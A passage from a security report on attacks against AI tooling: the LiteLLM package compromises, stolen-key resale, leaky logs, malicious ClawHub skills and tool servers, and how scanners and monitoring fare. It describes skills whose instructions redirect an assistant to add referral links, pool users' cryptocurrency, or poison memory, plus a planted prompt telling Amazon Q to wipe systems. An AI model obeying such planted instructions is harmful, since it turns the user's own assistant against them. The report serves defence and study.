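After the attack, LiteLLM set out to cancel every token for every internal system and outside supplier, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. This was more than the known attack chain required, but it was sensible because an intruder with owner-level access for eleven days could have copied secrets without leaving a trace in the surviving logs.

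LiteLLM replaced the key that signs its Docker images on 23 October. In mid-November it switched to a signing method that needs no stored key, which left one fewer secret to steal. On 2 November it also announced changes to its release schedule and a trial of a version with long-term support. If customers can stay on one version for longer, the company may have less reason to relax its approval rule to ship urgent fixes.

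Tighter permissions could have stopped the attack earlier. If the agents had used their own service account, with access only to the repositories they worked on, the master key wouldn't have led to access across the whole organisation. Approval should also require something that a thief can't copy from a server, such as a physical security key. Help Net Security reports that the attack didn't affect enterprise customers who used the company's private release channel, which shows the value of keeping systems separate.

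### Reselling stolen model access

Martin reports that the thieves behind the October release were testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload, to see which AI models each account could use. PyPI had removed the package after an hour and three quarters. A victim who heard about the attack then had less than three hours to replace the credentials before the testing began.

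Wiz links these tests to LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials to run models at someone else's expense. A thief can put the credentials behind a relay and sell access for less than the official price, while the account owner pays the provider. The keys in a gateway are easy to sell because they give what Check Point describes as "direct, billable access to AI providers". Buyers may not know the access is stolen.

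Sysdig, which introduced the term LLMjacking in 2024, estimated that an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. That was a worst case, in which the thief used an account's full allowance of an expensive model. Prices and limits have changed since then.

In November 2026, three companies that serve software developers disclosed break-ins. WorkOS provides login systems, while Northflank and Trigger.dev run their customers' programs. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, links these cases to a wider pattern of hackers stealing AI access tokens for LLMjacking (using someone else's AI account without permission) and using AI tools to speed up their attacks. Customers often have to give their keys to a company that runs their programs, so a single break-in there can expose the keys of many customers who made no mistake.

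A strict spending limit reduces the loss if a thief resells access, but the theft may cause harm that doesn't appear on the bill. If the stolen credential also gives access to a storage account, the owner has to check for copied conversations and altered model files.

### Leaks without a break-in

Software sometimes leaks secrets by recording them where too many people can read them. Each request to a gateway carries the caller's key in its headers. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported that its logs could include these headers in full when an operator's guardrail, a program that checks requests, returned the whole request as part of its result.

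Administrators could then see the keys in LiteLLM's spending records. The keys could also end up in traces (step-by-step records of each request), where anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them. The gateway kept answering normally, so users had no reason to suspect a leak. LiteLLM lists the duration of the leak as unknown.

Braintrust, a company that makes monitoring software for AI applications, had a similar bug in the code that connects its product to LiteLLM. Braintrust's *LiteLLM instrumentation may record provider credentials* says that an update stops the software from recording more keys but doesn't remove those in old traces. It advises affected customers to replace those keys as well as update. Otherwise, as long as the old traces exist, anyone who gains access to them could steal a key that may still work.

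AI assistants can also put secrets into logs. According to Help Net Security, LiteLLM has observed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in the body of a response. A gateway that logs responses would store the token. LiteLLM no longer gives this as the cause of the October attack, but the risk is a good reason to restrict who can read response logs.

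The obvious remedy is to mask credentials before writing a log, but masking can cause faults of its own. In August 2026 LiteLLM began to pass its records of failed requests through a function that masks credentials. The function mishandled these records, which roughly doubled in size with every retry. In September, according to LiteLLM, one customer's gateways repeatedly ran out of memory when a model provider kept failing and the Redis data store was unreachable.

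A key inside a mobile app is effectively public, because anyone who downloads the app can unpack it and look for the key. A developer should therefore keep the key on a server and have the app send its requests there. The server can then check who each user is and limit how much they spend.

An API key that is harmless when published can also become dangerous later. Google had long told developers that keys for services such as Maps were safe to put in web pages. In February 2026 the security company Truffle Security reported that some of these keys also gave access to Google's Gemini models if someone had turned on Gemini in the same project. It found 2,863 working keys of this kind on public websites. Their owners could have exposed paid access to the models without publishing anything new.

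Agent skills are packages of instructions that an AI assistant follows to do a task. A badly written skill may include instructions for the model to write a password or key directly into a message or command. The secret then reaches the model provider and may also remain in the conversation history. In February 2026 the security company Snyk examined nearly 4,000 skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace, and found flaws that exposed credentials in 283 of them, or about 7%. This count doesn't show how many people lost a key. A safer skill refers to a secret by name, and ordinary software inserts the value, so the model never sees it.

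### How many keys leak, and how long do they work?

GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for secrets and sells tools to prevent leaks, found about 29 million new secrets on public GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. About 1.3 million of them were for AI services, an increase of 81%. Some of this growth probably comes from more people using these services. The count leaves out private repositories, apps and logs, but it may include keys that their owners had already cancelled.

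Leaked secrets often remain valid for years. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked when it found them in 2022, and 64% still worked in 2026. This figure covers all kinds of secrets, so the share for AI keys could be different, but it suggests that LiteLLM's failure to cancel a key for 136 days was not unusual.

Some providers cancel a key automatically when GitHub finds it in public code. This works only if GitHub recognises the key's format and knows which company issued it. LiteLLM had created the master key for its own server, so no outside provider could have cancelled it.

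Attackers can get into some gateways without stealing a secret. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports on a Wiz scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways that were open to the internet. Of these, 9.6%, or about 290, accepted a default master key or required no login. A separate flaw (CVE-2026-59822) let callers use any made-up token to open a session with the tool-server interface on hundreds of gateways.

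Attackers look for these keys. From April to June 2026, Zenity Labs' decoys received more than 2,000 requests that tried to steal a master key through LiteLLM's connection test. LiteLLM had fixed the original flaw in 2024, but most of the requests used a variant that the fix didn't cover.

Regular rotation limits the damage from a leak that nobody notices or, as at LiteLLM, that nobody finishes dealing with. If an operator replaces a key every $T$ days and it leaks at a random point in that period, a thief can use it for $T/2$ days on average and never for more than $T$. With a 90-day rotation, the key that LiteLLM published on 27 May would have stopped working by 25 August at the latest. With a 180-day rotation, the chance that it still worked on 10 October would have been

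$$\frac{180-136}{180} \approx 24\%.$$

Rotating credentials every 90 days does little against thieves who test stolen ones within hours. Credentials that expire within an hour protect much better, as long as they can't be used to create longer-lasting ones. After a known theft, the operator should immediately cancel every exposed secret, starting with those that can reveal or create others.

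## How do malicious plugins cause harm through an honest model?

People install plugins on purpose and connect them to their files, email and accounts, so a malicious plugin's author gets access with the owner's consent, unlike an intruder who steals a key or hijacks a pipeline. The plugin can then cause harm even if the model's weights are unchanged and the model follows its instructions exactly.

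### Whose permissions does a plugin have?

OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps. Users extend it with skills from the ClawHub marketplace. A skill consists of a text file of instructions, SKILL.md, and often scripts for the assistant to run. According to The Hacker News, in early 2026 anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill.

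A skill runs with the user's permissions. Lakera, an AI-security company, found that OpenClaw skills could run any command, change files, read keys stored in the computer's settings and send data anywhere on the internet. Unlike phone apps, skills did not have to request access to particular things.

Tool servers often have the same access as the assistant that calls them. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tool on the user's machine inherits the assistant's access to files, including its stored memory and credentials. The tool receives only the parts of the conversation that the model passes to it as input. A malicious weather tool might therefore receive only a city name from a chat, yet still be able to read passwords stored on the disk.

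### Three routes to harm

**The plugin's code does the damage.** Koi (2026), a security company, found two ClawHub skills for searching Polymarket, a betting site. The searches worked, but one line among hundreds of ordinary ones let the attacker run commands on the user's computer whenever someone searched. Koi suggests that the attacker put it there because reviewers look mostly at installation code. Another skill posed as a weather tool and sent the assistant's credentials file to an outside web address. In all three cases the model only had to use the skill for its advertised purpose, so a more careful model would have made no difference.

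**Attackers use a plugin's documentation to trick the user into installing malware.** In a campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc, the instructions for 335 skills told users to install a helper program first. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't look inside. Mac users had to paste a command into the terminal. The program then stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

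OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes related skills whose 500 to 700 lines of professional-looking documentation repeated the demand in the setup, troubleshooting and summary sections. Koi identified the Mac malware as Atomic Stealer, while OpenSourceMalware thought it was probably a new strain of NovaStealer. The difference hardly matters to the victim, since both steal the same kinds of data.

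**The plugin's text misdirects the model.** *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a skill called money-radar that offered financial advice. Its instructions told the assistant to fetch a list of about 60 products from the skill author's website before answering any question, and to always use the referral links in the list. The recommendations looked impartial to the user, but the links credited the skill's author with the referral.

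A skill called letssendit directed assistants to pool their users' cryptocurrency in a wallet belonging to the skill's operator. The operator could then buy a new token at the lowest price and sell it once outsiders mistook the assistants' activity for real demand. *ClawdPwned*, an audit presented at a 2026 workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference, found a skill that wrote the attacker's text into the assistant's memory, where it can affect later conversations about other subjects.

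Only misdirection depends on the model's behaviour. A model that refused to send money to a stranger's wallet would have stopped letssendit, but not the hidden line in the Polymarket skills. Still, a model that obeys a skill like letssendit isn't necessarily faulty, because skills exist to give the model instructions and the user chose to install it.

The routes can overlap. Koi describes users who paste the ClawHavoc command themselves, while Unit 42 describes assistants that read the same kind of page and run the command for them. If the assistant can run the command without asking, the attack can succeed without fooling a person, and the model's caution is the last defence.

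### Updates that turn a plugin malicious

A plugin can be harmless when the user installs it and become dangerous later. In September 2025 someone published postmark-mcp on npm, the JavaScript registry. This tool server let AI assistants send email through a service called Postmark. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package, and that the impostor built trust over 15 versions before adding a backdoor in version 1.0.16. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports that the impostor had copied a legitimate project and added a single line, which sent the impostor a hidden copy of every email.

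Building that trust took little time. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the 15 harmless versions came out within about two days, and the version number made the package look much older than it was.

Koi, which discovered the backdoor, points out that an assistant has no way to notice it. Suppose the shop's assistant had used this server to confirm a refund. The model would have specified the customer's address and the text, and the server would then have added the extra recipient and returned the usual message that the email had gone out. A direct connection to the model provider avoids a hijacked gateway that could alter tool calls on their way to the application, but it would not have helped here because the malicious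 code was in the tool itself.

Koi put the package's downloads at 1,500 a week. Paubox, an email-security vendor, gives a total of 1,643 downloads before npm removed it. Both figures could be right if the package was available for only a week or two. Koi calls its weekly figure "compromised installations", which is an overstatement because automated systems also download packages and the early versions were harmless.

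An intruder can also slip a malicious update into somebody else's plugin. In July 2025, an intruder with an access token added malicious code to the public repository of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that programmers install as an extension to their editor. Amazon's cloud company, AWS (2025), says that version 1.84.0 automatically included the code. According to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*, that version came out on 17 July and nobody noticed the problem until 23 July.

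The malicious code added to Amazon's extension included a prompt that told the assistant to wipe the user's system, CyberInsider reports. The attacker claimed the aim was to expose "AI security theater". AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, so the incident doesn't show whether the model would have obeyed. Checking the publisher's name before installing the extension would not have revealed the problem, because it really did come from Amazon.

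Some plugins can change what they do without an update. The money-radar skill fetched its product list each time it ran, so its author could change the recommendations at any time. ClawHavoc skills often linked to a page on a text-sharing site, where the attackers could replace the command without changing the skill. Pinning a skill to an exact version protects against altered releases, but not against content the skill fetches later.

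### Connected services: the Vercel breach

Other AI tools run on their maker's servers and access the user's accounts from there, usually with OAuth tokens. These tokens let one service act in a person's account at another without the password. A breach of the tool's maker can therefore expose every connected account.

Context.ai released such a tool, AI Office Suite, in June 2025. Its AI agents could write documents and take actions in the user's other applications. Context.ai said in a statement on 19 April 2026 that it had discovered an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment in March. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, informed one affected customer and shut the product down. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also stolen users' OAuth tokens, which shutting down a server doesn't cancel.

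Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai adds that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access to its Google Workspace.

Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder then took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into internal systems. The intruder went on to decrypt some customers' environment variables, the settings where applications commonly keep keys and passwords.

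The intruder read variables that Vercel calls "non-sensitive", a label that refers to how they were stored. Customers hadn't marked them as sensitive, a setting that prevents anyone from reading a variable back. Many of them could have held database passwords or API keys, so Vercel told customers to replace them first. It also warned that deleting a project wasn't enough, because a stolen key would still give access to the system it belonged to.

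Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a small number of others. Together with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, it confirmed that nobody had tampered with its published packages. It closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after disclosing it. Trend Micro traces the attack to password-stealing malware at Context.ai around February, but neither Vercel's nor Context.ai's statement confirms this.

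This breach did not require any model to do anything wrong. The AI product was useful to the intruder because it held powerful tokens for many people's accounts. Vercel says the wider compromise may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations.

### How many ClawHub skills are malicious?

Several teams have audited ClawHub, and their results range from five malicious skills to more than 800.

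| Audit | Date | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSourceMalware | Early February 2026 | A search of the registry | Skills from accounts that spread malware | 386 |
| Koi | Early February 2026 | All 2,857 skills | Malware, backdoors and credential theft | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi, update | 16 February 2026 | More than 10,700 skills | The same | 824 (under 8%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2026 | 2,556 skills | Skills judged likely malicious, using a standard list of AI risks | 49 (1.9%) |
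| Lakera | 2026, after Koi's first audit | 4,310 skills, of which 221 in depth | Skills tied to ClawHavoc | 44 |
| Unit 42 | February to May 2026 | Skills that ClawHub had not blocked | Malware, evasion and financial deception | 5 |

Much of the difference comes from copies. OpenSourceMalware attributes 354 of its 386 skills to one account, including 28 near-identical versions of an "auto-updater". Without the ClawHavoc campaign, Koi's first audit would have found only six malicious skills. Counting campaigns would give a better idea of how many attackers there were than counting listings, which measures how many malicious skills a user is likely to run into.

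Timing probably explains much of the remaining difference. OpenSourceMalware places the large wave between 31 January and 2 February, and the *ClawdPwned* sample contains 301 fewer skills than Koi's. If the *ClawdPwned* sample was taken just before the wave, it would have missed most of it, and the two results would not conflict.

The audits also define malice differently. *ClawdPwned* counts a skill that collects full credit-card details and makes purchases by itself, and another that manipulates votes on Reddit. Lakera counts only skills from one known campaign. Their share is unclear, because the 44 it found are 20% of the skills it examined closely but 1% of those it collected. Unit 42 looked for skills that had escaped the marketplace's checks, so the five it found can't be used to estimate how common malicious skills are.

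There are other reasons to be cautious about some of the numbers. OpenSourceMalware's total seems to include at least one skill that its own list marks as harmless. *ClawdPwned* reports that 92.4% of malicious skills involved disclosure of sensitive information, but no whole number out of 49 gives that percentage, so it must be a share of something else. Koi and Unit 42 aren't independent, since Palo Alto Networks lists Koi's software among its own products. All four companies have a commercial interest in the subject.

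Lakera also found faults in skills with no sign of malice. About 70% of the 221 skills requested broader account access than they needed, and 43% built commands in a way that could let an outsider insert their own. Careless skills can also leak credentials. These honest mistakes can expose users, but counting such skills as malicious would greatly inflate the total.

None of the counts measures the number of victims. Lakera's 44 skills had at least 12,559 downloads, but anyone who downloaded one still had to run the command or let the assistant run it.

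### What passed ClawHub's checks

ClawHub first responded by letting users report skills, and it hid any skill with more than three separate reports. It then added automatic checks by VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus programs, and ClawScan, which analyses the skill's code.

These checks did not stop the five skills that Unit 42 found. Two posed as assistants for stock traders and used the same kind of fake installation step as ClawHavoc, but with a new server and new malware. ClawHub's automatic audit passed one of these two and gave no verdict on the other.

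A skill called omnicogg began with a malicious command and followed it with 22 megabytes of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip very large files to save time. The security company JFrog had publicly reported this skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. The remaining two, money-radar and letssendit, relied on instructions and a website rather than recognisable malware. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them, and in June it announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills.

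### MalTool: a test of the scanners

A marketplace can't easily measure how many malicious plugins its scanner misses, because it doesn't know about them. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by using AI coding models to write their own tools with 13 kinds of malicious behaviour, including stealing files, deleting records, downloading programs and wasting the computer's processing power.

A program called a verifier ran each tool in a controlled environment to see whether it worked. For file theft, for example, it checked that a test server had received the whole file. The verifier also rejected tools that were too similar to earlier ones. It broke each program into structures, such as a loop together with its contents, and calculated the similarity of two tools as

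$$\frac{\sum_k \min(m_k, n_k)}{\sum_k \max(m_k, n_k)},$$

where $m_k$ and $n_k$ count how often structure $k$ occurs in the first tool and in the second. If one tool has a certain loop three times and a file-reading step once, and the other has the loop twice and the same step once, the similarity is $(2+1)/(3+1) = 0.75$. The limit was 0.7, so the verifier would reject the newer tool and the coding model would try again.

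This produced 1,300 standalone tools, 100 for each behaviour. Hu and colleagues then hid such code in 5,727 real tools from public marketplaces, at points where it would run on every use. They kept another 4,846 real tools clean for comparison. The coding models' safety training didn't prevent any of this, and a working tool cost 1.3 to 3.3 US cents to produce with the commercial models.

The table averages their results over the 13 behaviours. The scanners examine whole repositories, so the last column is a share of the 1,147 repositories that contained the clean tools.

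| Scanner | Missed when standalone | Missed when hidden in a real tool | Clean repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | Over 99% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 1% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Any of the six | 26% | 8% | 66% |

VirusTotal mostly recognises malware that somebody has seen before, so newly written code passes. Bandit, which searches for risky patterns in code, flagged most of the hidden malware, but largely because it flags most real tools too, as the last column shows. Two of the researchers inspected 200 of the clean tools that the scanners had flagged and found nothing explicitly malicious.

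Hu and colleagues report that the six scanners combined were 81% accurate, the best result in the study. But a scanner that flagged everything as malicious would have been right 86% of the time, because the test contained 7,027 malicious tools and only 1,147 clean repositories.

The test may be harder for scanners than real attacks are in some ways. Its tools sent stolen data to an address on the same machine, whereas a real attacker needs an outside server, which a scanner might recognise. Some of the behaviours are also malicious only in context. One tool adds a row to a database, as many honest programs do, so a scanner could reasonably let it pass. The study also provides little evidence about ClawHavoc, whose attack was in the documentation rather than the code.

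### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better scanner would raise many false alarms, because most plugins are benign. Suppose 200 of 10,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It finds 180 malicious skills and misses 20. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 benign ones, so only 180 of its 670 alarms, or 27%, are correct.

In general, if a share $p$ of skills is malicious, and the scanner catches a share $r$ of these and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the proportion of correct alarms is

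$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}.$$

The same scanner's alarms would become less reliable as a marketplace removed malicious skills. If 11.9% of skills were malicious, as Koi found in early February, 71% of the alarms would be correct. If removals cut that share to 0.2%, only about 3.5% of the alarms would be correct.

In the first example, a marketplace that automatically blocks every flagged skill would shut out 490 legitimate ones. If people instead checked each flagged skill for 15 minutes, the work would take about 168 hours. The MalTool study's rates for hidden malware would give far worse results. With all six scanners, the marketplace would catch about 185 of the 200 malicious skills but raise about 6,400 false alarms. With the Cisco scanner alone, it would raise about 60 false alarms but miss 126 malicious skills.

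### Sandboxing, permissions and review

A sandbox limits what a plugin can reach. Lakera advises people to install skills only in isolated environments or on machines without sensitive data. In a well-isolated environment, the backdoor in the Polymarket skills would have given the attacker a command line with little worth stealing. A sandbox doesn't help a user who reads the fake instructions and pastes the command into a terminal outside it. It also wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, because the plugin did its damage by sending email, which is what users installed it to do.

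Permissions can narrow the access further. *ClawdPwned* proposes that each skill should list what it may use, see only the secrets it needs and get the user's confirmation for each sensitive action. The weather skill would then have had no access to the credentials file. Hu and colleagues warn that such rules are hard to write, since loose ones leave the user exposed and strict ones break legitimate tools. A permission to send email also doesn't prevent sending to hidden recipients unless it restricts who can receive the messages.

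People also approve requests without knowing what will follow. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw that let the software behind Amazon Q's plugins run commands from a project's configuration files once a programmer opened the project and agreed to trust it. Someone who has just downloaded a project to work on it will usually agree. A company can require an administrator, rather than individual employees, to approve each connected service. This might have prevented the "Allow All" grant at Vercel, but it can't prevent a later breach at a service that the administrator has approved.

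Review before publication catches known malware and obvious tricks, and signatures can show who published a plugin. But a marketplace has to repeat the review for every update, and reviewers can't see content that the plugin will fetch later. Unit 42 therefore recommends monitoring a skill's network connections after installation and comparing them with its documentation. This could have exposed the Polymarket backdoor, which contacted a server unrelated to Polymarket. It would have worked less well against money-radar, because that skill's instructions named the website it used.

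## What traces does a compromise leave on hosts, runners and registries?

An intruder who gets into a host or a pipeline has to act there, such as by starting a program, contacting an outside server or changing a setting. Operators can detect this by comparing the system with its expected state, a record of what it should do and contain. This works even against new malware. Unit 42's advice to compare a plugin's network connections with its documentation applies the same idea.

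Inference servers and runners suit this method because their work varies little. The shop's serving host should start one inference engine, load one weights file, and exchange data only with the gateway, the model storage and a logging service. New programs and new network connections are routine on an office laptop, but on this host they are rare enough to investigate each time. A runner starts more programs, but it repeats the same steps for every change to the code, so an operator can compare each run with the last.

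The comparison is less useful when normal work is unpredictable. A coding agent may run almost any command as part of its job. A runner that always installs the newest version of every package will regularly run new code, so pinning versions also makes monitoring easier.

### Signals and the logs that hold them

| Signal | Where to look | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| A connection to a new address | Firewall logs, and logs of the domain names that a machine looks up | A new supplier |
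| A request for cloud credentials | A monitor on the host that links connections to programs | The cloud provider's own software |
| An unexpected child process (a program started by another program) | The operating system's process log | A new version of the engine |
| A new administrator or forwarding rule | The gateway's audit log | A planned change |
| A workflow run that nobody started | The pipeline's run history | A scheduled job |
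| A package that differs from its public source | The registry and the project's repository | A build from a different commit |

Stolen data has to leave the machine, so outbound connections are often the best place to start. According to Boost Security, the attackers of March 2026 imitated LiteLLM's web address to blend into the logs of companies already using LiteLLM. Someone skimming a log could miss the imitation, but an automatic comparison with a list of known addresses would catch it. A domain's age is another clue, because attackers may register a new one for an attack. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the attackers registered a domain imitating Checkmarx's as part of their attack on that company.

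Attackers can avoid this check by using a reputable website. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) describes a back door in the October release that checked a GitHub repository every hour for the address of its next instructions. Many operators permit connections to GitHub, but a gateway does not need to read a stranger's repository every hour, so the regular timing could have revealed the back door.

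Requests for cloud credentials are harder to log. They go to the metadata service inside the cloud provider's network, so they don't pass through a firewall between the host and the internet. The provider's own software also has legitimate uses for the service. A monitor on the host can show which program made a request. The attacker on Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy used the engine's image loader, which shouldn't request credentials. If nobody notices the request, the cloud account's audit log may still show someone using the credentials from an unfamiliar address.

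Unexpected child processes exposed the March malware. Callum McMahon's computer began to stutter, with its processor at 100% and a system monitor taking tens of seconds to load, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026). *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the code that caused this. Python read the malicious file whenever it started, and the file started another copy of Python, which read the same file and started a third, and so on.

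Operators of live gateways saw the same thing. Trend Micro describes runaway processes and containers that the system shut down because they had used up their memory. The attackers almost certainly did not intend this, since crashing a machine does not help them steal from it. More carefully written malicious code could have run longer before anyone noticed.

Other traces on the host were easy to mistake for ordinary software. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* lists a back door called "sysmon", a name that suggests a system monitor, and temporary files whose names resemble those of the PostgreSQL database. Comparing the machine with a list of the files and services that belong on it would reveal both.

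ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* explains that an intruder who changes a gateway's settings can lock out the real administrators, so the settings matter as much as the programs. A gateway's audit log should record changes to its users, keys and models. LiteLLM's *v1.99.0* turned this log on by default for gateways with an enterprise licence. Operators without that licence should check that the log is on.

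An odd entry may not explain an attack. LiteLLM initially gave a mistaken explanation of the October theft after finding an unexpected user account with an innocuous name on its internal gateway, Help Net Security reports.

Pipelines record both code changes and workflow runs. In the GitHub campaign of November 2026, according to The Hacker News, one type of malicious commit had the message "ci: refresh build cache" but added about 1,500 lines to a workflow. A rule that alerts the owner to any change in a workflow file would catch this even if the stealer were unknown.

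Few owners seem to have reacted to the earlier warning sign, the pull requests that tested each account's access. The attacker opened 10,431 of these in repositories that the stolen accounts could write to but didn't own, and 92% were still open when Aikido checked. However, the oldest had been open for only a day or two, and many public repositories have nobody checking them daily.

### When a package doesn't match its source

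Anyone can compare a public package with the project's source code, without the victim's logs. According to ITPro, the security company Endor Labs found code in the March versions of LiteLLM that wasn't in the project's GitHub repository. IT-Administrator reports that the October release, version 1.107.0, also contained malware that wasn't in the official source code on GitHub.

A thorough comparison has to include every file that users can install. The October release had seven ready-to-install packages and a source archive. The archive contained an altered build file but none of the files that carried out the theft, so someone who opened only the archive could have missed most of the evidence.

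Legitimate releases can also fail a comparison with their source code. According to LiteLLM's release notes for version 1.99.0, the company built the PyPI package and the Docker image from different commits, though it expected them to work the same way. A scanner that compared both with one copy of the source could have raised a false alarm. Projects can prevent this by publishing the exact commit used to build each file.

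The usual command for checking the installed version of LiteLLM, `pip show litellm`, can run the malware again, because it starts Python and the October release ran the malware when Python started. IT-Administrator therefore passes on LiteLLM's advice to delete the malicious files from the command line before using pip. LiteLLM also warned that a machine without these files isn't necessarily clean.

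### How well do the alarms work?

Monitoring caught at least part of the March campaign while it was under way. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Breakdown* (Gilad, 2026) reports that the cloud-security company Upwind detected malicious commands on runners in several environments on 24 March. Python scripts were decoding hidden text and running it, and other commands were listing secrets and system information. The expected-state approach suits this case well because an ordinary test has little reason to do either.

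But Upwind sells security monitoring, and a success like this doesn't give a detection rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many compromised runners Upwind was monitoring, including any where it raised no alarm. The false-alarm rate matters just as much. If a company runs 20,000 pipeline jobs a day and a rule wrongly flags one in 1,000, its staff have 20 false alarms to investigate every day. If the rule wrongly flags one in 100,000, they have one every five days and are much more likely to take it seriously.

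### Who found the main attacks, and how quickly?

The table counts minutes from the moment the malicious code became available. All dates are in 2026 and all times are UTC.

| Malicious code | Went live | Who noticed, and how | First report | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI | 24 March, 10:39 | Users and researchers, one of them because his computer slowed down | 69 minutes | 152 minutes |
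| Telnyx on PyPI | 27 March | Researchers in PyPI's pool of trusted reporters, who reported it as malware | 105 minutes | 222 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI | 21 October, 11:39 | A researcher at Upwind, who reported malicious code in the package | 27 minutes | 104 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on Docker Hub | 21 October, 11:46 | The same researcher | 20 minutes | 154 minutes |
| Stealer in GitHub workflows | 10 November, 12:46 | Aikido and SafeDep, by searching public repositories | Within two days | The attacker usually reversed the change within minutes |

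The 69 minutes in the first row end at 11:48, when a researcher with the username isfinne posted a public warning on GitHub. PyPI received its first report about ten minutes later. InfoQ credits McMahon with the discovery, but he and isfinne may have noticed the malware independently. McMahon used Claude to help confirm the malware in an isolated container, and Claude suggested where to report it.

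Attackers sometimes announce their plans. Boost Security says that on the same morning, the researcher Adnan Khan saw messages in TeamPCP's Telegram channel that promised another large attack and hinted at a project with more than 35,000 stars. Another researcher, Rami McCarthy, worked out that the project was LiteLLM.

Outsiders found all of these attacks before the publishers did, although McMahon was also a victim. PyPI's LiteLLM report counts 13 reports from users in March. In October, Upwind researcher Lidor Machluf reported the attack at 12:06, and Jensen and Wang write that LiteLLM became aware of it shortly before 13:00. Outsiders also discovered the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign in May and the hidden recipient in postmark-mcp.

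Operators still can't leave detection to outsiders. These attacks involved public packages and repositories, which any researcher can inspect, but outsiders can't list the programs on a company's serving host or read its gateway's audit log. The sample is also skewed, because a company that catches an intruder early may never publish the case. Context.ai discovered its own intruder but at first missed part of the theft.

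Malicious packages can also stay available after someone reports them. In March, 72 of the 152 minutes of availability came after PyPI received the first report. If people downloaded the packages at a steady rate, about 56,000 of the 119,000 downloads happened in those 72 minutes. PyPI quarantined the Telnyx package automatically once trusted reporters had flagged it, but this still took 117 minutes from the first report.

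In October the researchers were faster, but 77 of the 104 minutes passed after Machluf reported the release. The attacker had published it at 4:39 a.m. California time. The Docker images stayed up longer than the PyPI package because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry. A project that publishes to several places needs someone on call who can withdraw a release from all of them.

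Both LiteLLM attacks took much longer when measured from the theft of credentials. The October attacker stole the engineers' tokens on 10 October, almost eleven days before anyone reported the malicious release. The malicious code in the altered Amazon Q extension never ran, so it couldn't produce the crashes or strange connections that exposed other attacks.

### What hides or removes the traces?

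Valid credentials make an intruder's actions look like an employee's. The tokens stolen from LiteLLM came from sessions that had already passed two-factor authentication. Jensen and Wang explain that GitHub therefore didn't ask for it again, even before sensitive changes. They believe the attacker split the release between two engineers' tokens so that the audit log would look normal.

The attacker couldn't make everything look normal. According to Jensen and Wang, the attacker first tried to change the release code through the usual approval process and failed, then used the owner's token to switch off the repository's restrictions. The Hacker News dates these changes to between 10:08 and 11:08, up to 91 minutes before the malicious package appeared. An alert that woke someone whenever a release repository's restrictions were switched off might have prevented the release.

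Intruders also delete records. After the token theft, the LiteLLM attacker deleted the records of the release runs between 11:53 and 11:54 on 21 October, about 12 minutes before Machluf's report. Help Net Security says this limited the logs available to investigators. They still had build records for the container image, which named the copycat repository as the image's source.

In the November campaign, the attacker usually reversed the malicious commits and deleted the run logs, often along with the runs themselves. A clean repository and run history are therefore not proof that the repository's secrets are safe.

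Deleting a workflow run can leave a trace, because GitHub numbers each workflow's runs in order. A list that goes from 41 to 43 is missing a run. The Hacker News describes a missing run number on the attacker's commit as a more reliable sign of theft than the files and labels that the stealer sometimes left behind. An owner may also have deleted a run for innocent reasons, so a gap is the strongest evidence when it coincides with a suspicious commit. The gap doesn't show which secrets the run copied, so the owner has to replace every secret the workflow could reach.

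Attackers can also hide public warnings. About 20 minutes before PyPI quarantined the packages, the March attacker closed isfinne's warning, so anyone searching LiteLLM's open issues during that time would not have found it.

### Logs that the intruder can't change

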